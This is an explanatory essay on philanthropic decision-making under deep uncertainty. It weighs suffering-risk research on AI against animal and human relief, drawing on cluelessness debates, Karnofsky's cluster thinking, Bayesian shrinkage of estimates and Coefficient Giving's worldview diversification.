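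The authors also admit that their theory may not always recommend gathering information, even when that seems intuitively required. Suppose a study could tell the donor whether the research would help or backfire. The theory might recommend a study that was sure to settle the matter and had no side effects, since the donor would use the answer only to do good. But publishing a real study could itself make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. The donor would then have to set aside the beings threatened by AI, whom the study was meant to help. The only effect left to weigh would be a patient's loss of 2 units of pain relief, which counts against the study. This is awkward for a funder considering the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on when to intervene, which aims to find out whether the future has to be set aside at all.

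### The essay competition

The cluelessness competition announced in June attracted 76 essays. Their main target was DiGiovanni's unawareness argument, according to which nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced on 29 August that Elliott Thornley had won the first prize of $2,500. Magnus Vinding and an anonymous author called Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. Vinding had also entered under a pseudonym, because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review was fairer.

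The judges have not awarded a separate prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning approaches, but "their minds have not been significantly changed". Their decision is weak evidence about whether the unawareness argument is correct. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, and Andreas Mogensen, who wrote the paper on nets and wishes. They were well placed to spot a weak objection, but they had also spent years working on the view being challenged. Their comments on individual essays are more informative than the prize decision.

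### Thornley's coin

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, starts with a case in which you have no idea whether a claim is true. Your set of probabilities for the claim runs from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for sure. Each gamble has less than a 1% chance of success under some of these probabilities, so neither beats saving one life for sure under all of them. The unanimity rule therefore permits saving just one life.

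A fair coin could decide which gamble to take, the first on heads and the second on tails. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected number of lives saved is (0.5 × 100*p*) + (0.5 × 100(1 − *p*)) = 50, whatever the value of *p*. The coin toss beats saving one life for certain under every probability assignment, so even someone who insists on unanimity among the assignments should prefer it.

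More generally, given some technical conditions, if an option isn't best under any assignment in the set, some lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. DiGiovanni's conclusion can therefore be false even if his three premises are true. Thornley proposes avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one assignment. To find one, you can ask what probabilities you would give if forced to state numbers, and choose the option that is best under those probabilities. Thornley remarks that this is almost where the debate began, with people picking a probability function and maximising expected value.

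Real options that are never best are hard to identify. Thornley's example was a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Thornley argued that no amount of armchair reflection could convince you that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so $5 could never be best. A commenter pointed out that $5 might tie with those amounts, in which case it could still be joint best, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. The replacement test is whether reflection could lead you to rank the donation best or joint best among all your options, which is much harder to answer.

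According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton called the argument "really neat" but doubted that being best under one assignment is much of a recommendation. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future and terrible on another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He would not let such thin support override other plausible moral views. He also dislikes preferring a coin toss when you know that, however the coin lands, you will no longer prefer the option it gives you. This objection is somewhat weakened because Thornley's rule never requires anyone to toss a coin, and the coin toss serves to show that choosing the sure life is a mistake.

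### Reasons that come from persons

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the version that Kollin and colleagues rejected. In the case of Ada, Ben and Cleo, Ada would beg the donor to choose plan A. Ben and Cleo, knowing only what the donor knows, could accept either plan. If altruistic reasons come from individual people, the donor has a reason to choose plan A and none to choose plan B. Plan B has the larger total only if someone pools Ben's and Cleo's prospects before asking what either of them would want.

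To show what pooling can hide, *Impartial Partially* borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, negative as well as positive, and each person then gains 100 units. There is still exactly one person at every level, so an anonymous list of welfare levels is unchanged, though everyone is better off. This is good evidence that it matters who gets what, but weaker evidence that Ada's 1 unit should outweigh the 10 extra units that Ben and Cleo are certain to gain between them under plan B. Ben and Cleo would surely both prefer plan B if they could agree in advance to split whatever it brought.

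Mogensen objects that the verdict depends on how the donor identifies people. The donor could use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get the 20 units under plan B. Twiggy is Cleo if the law passes and Ben if it fails, and plan A is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

The problem gets worse with people who don't exist yet. Even small delays change who is born, so almost any large grant will lead to a different set of future people. Clifton gives the example of Alice, who will have a happy life if the donor chooses one option and will never exist if the donor chooses the other. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, Alice has a clear stake in the choice, and so do countless other possible people on both sides. The donor then can't bracket out the effects on any of these people, but also has no way to add those effects up.

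Impartial Partially replies that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, so the prospect of a happy Alice is no reason for or against creating her. If Alice would suffer terribly, however, she would have a complaint that counts against the option that created her. When a grant would save a child from malaria but might also bring a suffering Alice into existence, the balance may be unclear, and on this view the donor may then choose either option.

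Kollin and colleagues suggest avoiding these difficulties by treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries. A region of the Earth in the year 2500 exists whatever the donor does, and the donor can set that region aside because they have no idea which option would make things go better there. Impartial Partially quotes Clifton's concession that regions don't seem to matter morally, whereas persons might. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he would rather count moments of a person's life than whole persons. He still doubts that the best-motivated versions will give practical guidance, because nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

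### Vinding's degrees of preference

Vinding objects to the unanimity rule itself. Suppose the expected value of a vaccination programme, compared with doing nothing, is somewhere between −0.01 and 500 lives. The rule doesn't rank the two options. But if trivial evidence raises the lower end to 0.01, the rule ranks the programme strictly above doing nothing. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees and change gradually as the evidence does.

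Aldred and Tremlett describe the formula he offers as an example. Take the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges and divide it by the sum of their half-widths:

degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

A result of 0 means no preference, and a result of 1 means the ranges just touch. In the table for relief and research, relief runs from 1 to 3, so its midpoint is 2 and its half-width is 1. Research runs from −90 to 110, so its midpoint is 10 and its half-width is 100. The degree of preference for research is (10 − 2) / (100 + 1) = 8/101, or about 0.08.

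That preference is very slight, and it depends on endpoints nobody can estimate. If the best case for research were 94 instead of 110, the two midpoints would be equal. If it were 90, the formula would favour relief by 2/91. Clifton's main worry is that the edges of people's sets of probabilities are hopelessly fuzzy, so it may be unclear whether even the degree of preference is positive or negative.

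Clifton also objects that the formula's ranking can depend on things the choice doesn't affect. For example, relief might be worth 1 in each of three forecasts of the future, while research is worth 0, 0 and 4. The midpoint for research is 2, so research ranks higher. Suppose something else, worth 10, −10 and 0 in the three forecasts, will happen whichever project the donor funds. Including it makes the totals 10, −10 and 4 for research, with a midpoint of 0, and 11, −9 and 1 for relief, with a midpoint of 1. Relief now ranks higher, although nothing about the projects has changed. Clifton would rather explore using the midpoint of the differences between two options, which removes the shared background. That rule can rank options in a circle, though he isn't sure this is a fatal flaw in a graded preference.

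More basically, Mogensen wasn't sure what a graded answer would mean, since whether to prefer one option to another seems to call for a yes or a no. Nobody has yet found a graded rule that avoids these problems. Vinding's objection to the unanimity rule still stands, since it doesn't depend on the particular formula.

Vinding recommends betting on whatever is best justified. His leading candidates are research to improve people's estimates and the growth of flexible resources, such as money and capable people, because both could help with whatever turns out to matter. But more money and talent could also do more damage if the wrong people controlled them, so it is uncertain whether these bets would do more good than harm. Vinding's case for them rests on the claim that the reasons in favour are stronger.

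### Which theory would move the money?

The unanimity rule alone would not require a funder to move any money. In the table, relief does better under some assignments and research under others, so a funder of research may continue or switch. Thornley's rule also permits both, because each is uniquely best under some assignment. If the funder then follows the numbers they would give if pressed, the choice depends on those numbers. The donor in the first example, who put the chance of success at 3% and of backfire at 2%, would stay with the research.

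Vinding's approach might move money within the field more than out of it. A preference of 0.08 is a poor reason to spend a large sum on an intervention, but Vinding's enthusiasm for better estimates would support studying which interventions are safe, and could also support saving the money.

Of the theories here, only bracketing by regions of space and time implies that the funder in the table should move the money to relief. Bracketing by persons probably gives no verdict, at least if complaints from people who would suffer count. Funding research and funding relief would each lead to the birth of some people who would suffer and would otherwise never have existed. Each of these people has a clear complaint against the option that led to their birth, and nobody can say which set of complaints is larger. The recommendation to move the money therefore depends on bracketing by regions rather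 than persons, a choice that even Clifton finds hard to justify morally.

A funder unsure which theory is right might still decide by bracketing. DiGiovanni has suggested, in another passage that Impartial Partially quotes, that a moral view with no preference between two actions gives no reason to object to either, and so carries no weight in the choice. The unanimity rule, which prefers neither option, would then not count against moving the money. But Vinding's formula favours research, if only slightly, so a funder who also takes it seriously must decide how much weight to give the formula and how much to give bracketing.

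If the funder does follow bracketing, the measured results of relief matter again, because they determine which relief qualifies. The nurse's painkiller clearly helps the patient, but the results of the large 2017 trial of loans to Bangladeshi farm workers were compatible with either a fall or a rise in migration. A funder whose estimates of the loans' effects ranged from harm to help would have to set those borrowers aside, as it does the beings threatened by AI.

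## How much should a large but fragile estimate count?

Bracketing doesn't help a funder who thinks suffering-risk research does slightly more good than harm on average. This funder has an estimate of the research's value, and the estimate may be enormous, but a little more thought could overturn it. They could act on the estimate anyway, shrink it, or limit its influence on the decision.

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared two ways of handling large but fragile estimates. Sequence thinking means deciding by one chain of best guesses, in which a single large number can settle the result. Cluster thinking means weighing several perspectives and limiting how much each uncertain one can count, with lower limits for less robust ones.

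### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds that people will colonise space. A donor who uses sequence thinking estimates the lives saved per dollar by vaccination, then halves the figure because the costs and evidence may be worse than they look, and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. For the space charity, the donor multiplies a small change in the probability of colonisation by the value of colonisation, measured in lives. The donor then cuts the result by 95% because it is speculative, by another 75% for doubts about the organisation, by another 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better track record.

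These cuts leave a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000125). The space charity therefore still has the higher estimate if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's. That could easily be the case if colonisation would make trillions of lives possible, and the space charity does remain ahead in Karnofsky's example.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts separately. The calculation for the space charity counts only a little in its favour because it is so uncertain. The calculation for vaccination, the quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the track record all favour vaccination. The donor is fairly confident of each, so the donor chooses vaccination. Karnofsky calls this limit on the weight of uncertain perspectives "sandboxing". With sandboxing, a very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times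 as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

### Relief and suffering-risk research

The $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk sought for 2026 would spare about 800,000 hens from cages, on The Humane League's estimate. A sequence thinker could compare this with research using the following invented numbers. An AI catastrophe would be as bad as caging 10¹⁸ hens, and its probability is 1%. The research will raise or lower that probability by one part in 100,000 of its current value. The donor thinks there is a 51% chance that the research lowers it and a 49% chance that it raises it. The expected benefit is

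10¹⁸ × 0.01 × 0.00001 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 2 billion hens.

If the donor applies Karnofsky's cuts, the research is worth 250,000 hens and relief is worth 200,000. But if the research has a 49% chance of helping instead of 51%, it is worth −250,000 hens. The cuts don't protect against this mistake, because repeatedly multiplying a positive number by 5% never makes it negative. The research is worth more than relief if its chance of helping is above 50.8%. If the catastrophe were a million times worse, the threshold would be 50.0000008%, so the larger the stakes, the more the decision depends on whether the donor's guess is above or below 50%.

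A cluster thinker might weigh these perspectives instead:

| Perspective | Favours | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess at expected value | Research, if it helps more than it harms | Very low |
| Observed results | Relief | High for the best-tested programmes |
| Ability to correct mistakes | Relief | Fairly high |
| Neglect by other funders | Research | Moderate |
| Opinion among people who study suffering risks | Research, moderately | Low, since they chose the field |
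| Ordinary moral judgement | Relief, especially for humans | Moderate, but poor on animals |
| Unmeasured side effects | Neither | Very low |

Most people who filled in such a table would probably choose relief. But the rows on observed results and correcting mistakes largely reflect the same fact, that people can see what relief does. In the comments under his essay, Karnofsky conceded that his more formal model had treated perspectives as independent, which exaggerates how much robustness each new perspective adds. A donor who merged the two rows might still choose relief, but by a smaller margin.

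### Reasons to distrust a single chain

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one missing or badly estimated number can make the result of a calculation badly wrong. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's list of ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each is 65%, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual plans look too good, because people overlook things that must go right. In suffering-risk research, an overlooked step might also turn a benefit into a harm.

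He also expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects that nobody has listed. In his experience, following common-sense morality tends to have unexpected benefits, and violating it unexpected harms. He thinks expert opinion often predicts which conclusion undiscovered arguments will support. This directly answers the problem of unawareness, but the experience behind it covers only years or decades, so the answer is more plausible for a malaria programme's next decade than for the whole future.

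Cluster thinking also offers some protection against people who justify clear harms with speculative benefits. Karnofsky argues that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. He imagines a drunk person who has an ingenious argument for jumping from a height. The person could try to give the argument less weight because they are drunk, but their drunkenness would also affect their choice of how much less. A fixed limit on how much any strange argument can count would be safer.

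This is a good reason not to sabotage an AI company because of a theory about suffering in the distant future. It is a much weaker reason not to pay someone to study the theory, which does no clear harm. Any harm the research might do is speculative, so cluster thinking limits the weight of that worry too.

### Forecasting over decades

Karnofsky adds that cluster thinking resembles the methods of successful forecasters, who combine several models and distrust any that gives a wildly different answer. He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock's work on political judgement. If the output of one part of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of 10 billion, the system's designers would suspect a coding error.

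Much of the evidence for this comes from short-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He explains in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that he could learn little, because forecasters were often too vague, rarely stated how confident they were, and sometimes predicted things that are hard to check.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change. By 2022 the outcomes were known. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if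 the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When the experts thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But experts on borders did no better than other forecasters, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. On both topics, the average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

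This is modest support for combining judgements, even over decades. But there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give them a reasonable chance of success. The forecasters were also estimating probabilities, which can't exceed one, so nobody could dominate the average by claiming that the stakes were a billion times higher. The study therefore doesn't show that donors should cap the weight they give to the size of a catastrophe. The forecasters also didn't have to predict how their own actions would change an outcome 25 years later, as a funder of suffering-risk research needs to do.

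One result is a reason not to rely too heavily on experts. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that when a rare disaster happens, the best forecasters will look bad if they were more dismissive of it than everyone else. A donor who ignores suffering risks because most experts seem unworried could be making the same mistake.

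### Paying for ideas without acting on them

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, but he thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. Someone who sets out each step of an argument can reach conclusions that convention would have ruled out, and others can see exactly where they disagree. Sequence thinking also makes it harder to ignore large differences in scale. Karnofsky admits he at first resisted several arguments he later found important, including some about global catastrophes, because he had underestimated the work behind them.

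He therefore advises making some bets on novel ideas, even ones that are probably flawed. A good bet should help people test and improve the idea without getting in the way of better bets. He gives the example of GiveWell's own recommendations of 2006 and 2007. GiveWell's figures for the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, but donors who publicly followed its recommendations helped it attract attention and improve. In contrast, quietly acting on a new idea may do more harm than good on average, because the idea is unlikely to be right in its first form.

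This supports funding suffering-risk research while postponing interventions based on it, but only if critics can examine the research. They can readily examine the experiments on malicious personas, but the work on when to intervene is largely private. GiveWell could also visit the charities it recommended and learn that its figures were wrong, an advantage that suffering-risk researchers lack.

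### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky had made a more mathematical argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He begins by pointing out that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. With the same method, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and the second would score 4.70.

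For charities, the equivalent of the imaginary reviews is a prior, a view about how much good such projects usually do, which the donor holds before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *x*, with an error that also follows a bell curve and has standard deviation *e*. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the adjustment. The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

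adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Suppose a typical project does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. A donor estimates that a relief project does 5 units, with an error of 1, so the adjusted estimate is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The donor also estimates that a research project does 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000, so the adjusted estimate is (1 + 0.001)/(1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. The larger estimate barely changes the donor's starting assumption of 1 unit, so relief is the better choice.

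The size of the error matters more here than the size of the claim. If the donor could reduce the error on the research estimate to 10, the adjusted figure would be about 10.9, and the donor would favor research. When the error grows in proportion to the claim, as in Karnofsky's examples, a more extreme claim changes the donor's estimate less. This is his answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse.

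The adjustment doesn't imply that the research is harmful. The adjusted estimate always lies between the prior mean and the original estimate, so it can be negative only if one of those is negative. The adjustment also discounts fragile arguments that the research backfires. For example, an estimate of −1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 0.999. To conclude that the research does harm on average, the donor needs a prior that such projects usually do harm, or better evidence that this one does.

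The donor is still less sure that the research is good than that the relief project is. After the adjustment, the chance that the research's true value is below zero is about 16%, the same as for a typical project before anyone has examined it. The chance for the relief project is about 1 in 90,000. This difference matters to a donor who particularly wants to avoid doing harm, but a donor who maximises expected value has already accounted for it in the adjusted estimate.

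### Which prior?

A donor could compare suffering-risk research with all charities, all scientific research, or past attempts to influence the distant future, and these groups might have very different averages. Karnofsky says he can't usefully state a prior for charities in general and relies partly on intuition.

The spread of cost-effectiveness among charities matters as much as the average. David Barry, commenting under the 2011 essay, considered a claim that a programme could save a life for $100, and assumed that only the top 5% of charities do this well. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they span only one.

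The bell curve may be wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, objected in the comments that real interventions don't fit a normal or log-normal curve. For example, some do net harm, which a log-normal curve doesn't allow. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applies the same formula to GiveWell's charities, but says it uses bell curves mainly for convenience.

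A prior with fatter tails gives more probability to extreme values, which can reverse the result. Suppose the donor is 99% confident in the original prior but thinks there is a 1% chance that a project belongs to a rare class with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1,000, which includes enormous harms as well as enormous benefits. The relief estimate of 5 still becomes about 3, but the research estimate of 1,000 now becomes about 5.5 instead of 1.001. The research now ranks higher because of the 1% probability, which the track record of ordinary charities could not confirm or rule out.

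### Picking the best-looking option

Estimates need shrinking even if each one is as likely to be too high as too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, because they tend to choose options they have overestimated. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page reproduces, three options are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

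If ten options are all worthless and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it will average about 1,540. A funder who searches through many speculative ways to prevent an AI catastrophe and picks the one with the highest estimate should therefore expect much of that estimate to be error. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but the pattern remained. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the true values of the options are further apart.

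Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment like Karnofsky's, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both they and his team used hierarchical models, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. This works well for dozens of health programmes with measured results, but suffering-risk projects have no such results to show how much they really vary.

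### Objections to limiting large numbers

The two methods can be hard to tell apart, because a careful sequence thinker uses expert opinion and track records when setting each probability, and a cluster thinker includes a calculation among the perspectives. Ord made a similar point about the 2011 essay, which he thought conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Amodei replied that the practical question was just as important, because thinking in expected values may be the wrong level of detail, like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Karnofsky agrees that the methods converge when a calculation is robust enough. The methods still differ over fragile calculations, because only a cluster thinker stops a calculation's influence from growing with the stakes.

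Robert Wiblin, commenting on the 2014 essay, thought this limit could be a serious mistake. Suppose a cluster thinker already gives a space charity top marks for importance but prefers another charity overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. The space charity's score can't rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails when the stakes are highest, so its average result could be worse. Karnofsky replied that a fully rational thinker might also leave the decision unchanged, and that some of the mistakes he hoped to avoid were bad on average as well as common.

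Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, asked about someone considering an action that would clearly be weird, rude and against company policy, and that might, though they are uncertain, cause a nuclear meltdown. The possible meltdown should surely count for more than the rudeness. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits how much weight a perspective gets but doesn't determine it. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, but an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little.

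For suffering-risk research, then, the dispute is about how uncertain the argument is. Someone who finds the case for reducing malice in AI systems moderately robust can give it substantial weight without abandoning cluster thinking. Carl Shulman suggested that some of the huge gaps between estimates for different causes come from unequal treatment, such as counting effects on future generations for one cause but not another. He expected the gaps to narrow once people made the strongest case for each cause, though he noted that causes might still differ in whether they were expected to do good or harm.

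Another difficulty is "regression to normality", Karnofsky's name for demanding more robust evidence for stranger conclusions. Conventional opinion has long neglected animals, so someone who trusted it in 1970 would have had little reason to campaign against cages. Karnofsky accepts that regression to normality can lead people to conform to seriously mistaken beliefs. He thinks most people defer to normality far too much, but that effective altruists do so too little. For a donor today, the principle supports funding malaria nets more clearly than helping hens. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the suffering of digital minds should explain why convention would be a better guide to their suffering than it was to that of chickens.

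Cluster thinking also makes it easier to rationalise. Helen Toner observed that a person who replaces each refuted argument with a new one might be weighing many perspectives or might just be defending a conclusion. Beckstead worried about rationalising this way himself, since someone with ten arguments can lose one and feel that nine remain. Karnofsky agreed that weighing many perspectives is often hard to tell apart from rationalising.

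### GiveWell's current practice

GiveWell now combines the two methods. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness estimates the most important input into its grant decisions, but also extremely rough. It relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when two programmes have similar estimates. Since May 2026 it has generally looked for programmes at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to people in poverty.

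GiveWell makes most of its sceptical adjustments to the numbers that go into a calculation. For example, it cuts the 10% rise in adult income from the Kenyan deworming trial by 87%, to about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it looks implausibly large. It takes the results for seasonal malaria drugs almost at face value, because several good trials broadly agree. Both examples come from GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), which also endorses cluster-style thinking as a way to handle unknown unknowns.

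That document describes a case where GiveWell had trusted noisy data. It had reduced the estimated effect of malaria nets by 59% in Chad because of insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It decided the gap was mostly noise and planned to correct it. Noah Haber, an outside critic, had recommended that GiveWell choose programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined because it had already adjusted the inputs for uncertainty and would be penalising it twice. It acknowledges that it rarely sees the true values it would need to check whether its adjustments help. It also says it has no settled view on how much weight to give factors outside its models. One such factor, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Research Strategy"*, is how much it could learn from a grant.

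GiveWell also decided to publish more ranges. For malaria nets in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times the value of cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. A funder estimating the same range for suffering-risk research might well put the 25th percentile below zero, meaning net harm, and would have no comparable case, such as a neighbouring country, to check the estimate against.

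## What does worldview diversification recommend, and to whom?

A cluster thinker limits how much a fragile estimate can count in a single decision. A funder with enough money can also keep several views of what matters and give each its own budget. Holden Karnofsky described this approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern values, facts or how far to trust weak evidence, and these can be hard to separate.

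Karnofsky compared campaigns against cages with malaria nets. He estimated that a dollar spent on the campaigns would spare 200 hens from cages, and supposed that this would make two years of each hen's life 25% better, which is equivalent to 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. Nets cost about $100 per year of human life saved, so $100 could buy either 10,000 hen-years or one human year. A donor who values one human year as much as 100 hen-years would think the campaigns 100 times better than nets, while one who gives hens no weight would think the campaigns worthless. The two are about equally good only within a narrow range of weights, so a funder who picks a weight and maximises will nearly always spend everything on one of them, and Karnofsky didn't trust any weight enough to do that.

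### From the 2018 plan to current spending

In 2018 Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a provisional plan. It distinguished a long-term worldview from two near-term ones, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. It planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standards for judging grants. It expected the long-term buckets to get at least half of the money, and about 10% to go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant following GiveWell's recommendations.

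Feedback was one reason for keeping some near-term work. If the funder spent everything on the long term, it would hardly ever see what its grants had achieved, and would struggle to learn or to build a track record. The plan set aside 10% for straightforward charity for a different reason: its author thought that other board members would worry more about deceiving themselves if they funded only ambitious projects. Both reasons support adding relief to a portfolio of speculative work, but not replacing the speculative work with relief.

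Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing** gives priority to evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- **Global Catastrophic Risk** aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** looks for improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
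- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to other animals.

The funder's spending has grown very fast. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the 2025 figure for people and farm animals comes from its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
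|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| People and farm animals | – | Over $400 million | $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations alone |

In 2025, AI and biosecurity together received about as much funding as work to help people and farm animals. This doesn't show whether the funder kept to its 2018 expectation, because preventing an AI catastrophe would also help people alive now. The funder's commitment to GiveWell continues beyond this year and totals $4.5 billion over three years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

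Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) mainly cites the large amount of new philanthropic money the funder expects in the coming years, which makes it worth spending sooner. GiveWell's stronger feedback loops were a minor reason, mentioned near the end. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, also saw the grants as a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, because they are safer and better evidenced than much of what the funder supports. Otis Reid, who runs its health and wellbeing work, thought that comparing the cost-effectiveness of grants already accounted for both points.

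### Values that share no common scale

Coefficient Giving finds most compelling the argument that some worldviews are incommensurable, meaning they share no obvious scale, though it acknowledges that this is controversial. If one person cares about the total welfare of all sentient beings and another about bonds between people living now, they disagree about what kind of thing matters, and there may be no way to convert between their units.

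The 2018 plan shows how the choice of unit can decide the answer. Suppose a funder gives a 50% probability to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and 50% to the view that it counts for nothing. Measured in humans, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so one human is worth 200 chickens. If the funder measures in chickens instead, one human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. If that number is a billion, the average is about 500 million chickens, even though the funder's beliefs haven't changed. Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to measure in humans, but had no clear principle for doing so.

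Coefficient Giving tends to allocate money by how credible it finds each worldview, instead of comparing them all on one metric. It accepts that the result won't do the most good by any single standard.

### Diminishing returns

A funder who can compare everything on one scale may still have reason to split money between causes, because the best projects in a cause can absorb only so much. After that, each extra dollar achieves less.

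Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending *x* million dollars on research prevents 2√*x* units of suffering, and spending *y* million on relief prevents √*y* units. Research prevents twice as much suffering as relief for the same budget, and in either cause the funder must quadruple the money to double the result. With $100 million, spending everything on research prevents 20 units, spending everything on relief prevents 10, and splitting the money evenly prevents about 21.2.

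The split is best when an extra dollar does as much good in either cause. An extra million for research prevents about 1/√*x* units, and an extra million for relief prevents about 1/(2√*y*). These are equal when *x* is four times *y*, so research should get $80 million and relief $20 million. Together they prevent about 22.4 units, 12% more than research alone, even though the funder has no doubts about its values and has measured everything.

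The gain from splitting the budget shrinks quickly when one cause is much better. If research were ten times as good as relief at any given budget, relief should get only about $1 million of the $100 million, and the split would beat research alone by just 0.5%. Someone who thinks suffering-risk research is thousands of times as good as relief therefore can't justify a large relief budget this way, unless useful research projects run out. They might well run out, since the Center on Long-Term Risk was asking for only $400,000, and a gift of $80 million would far exceed what it could sensibly spend.

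Both causes must also do good on average. If the research were expected to backfire, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, however steeply the returns to relief diminished.

Returns diminish faster in some kinds of work than in others. Coefficient Giving thinks extra money for GiveWell loses effectiveness more slowly than extra money for its own health and wellbeing programmes. One reason is that GiveWell often pays for the direct delivery of vaccines or bed nets, which is easier to expand than research or advocacy. A funder with a fast-growing budget will therefore tend to give a larger share of it to direct delivery, even if its opinion of research hasn't changed.

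### Being able to change course

Diversifying has option value because a funder may come to favour a different worldview in ten years' time. If it already has staff, contacts and grantees in the areas that worldview supports, it can expand quickly.

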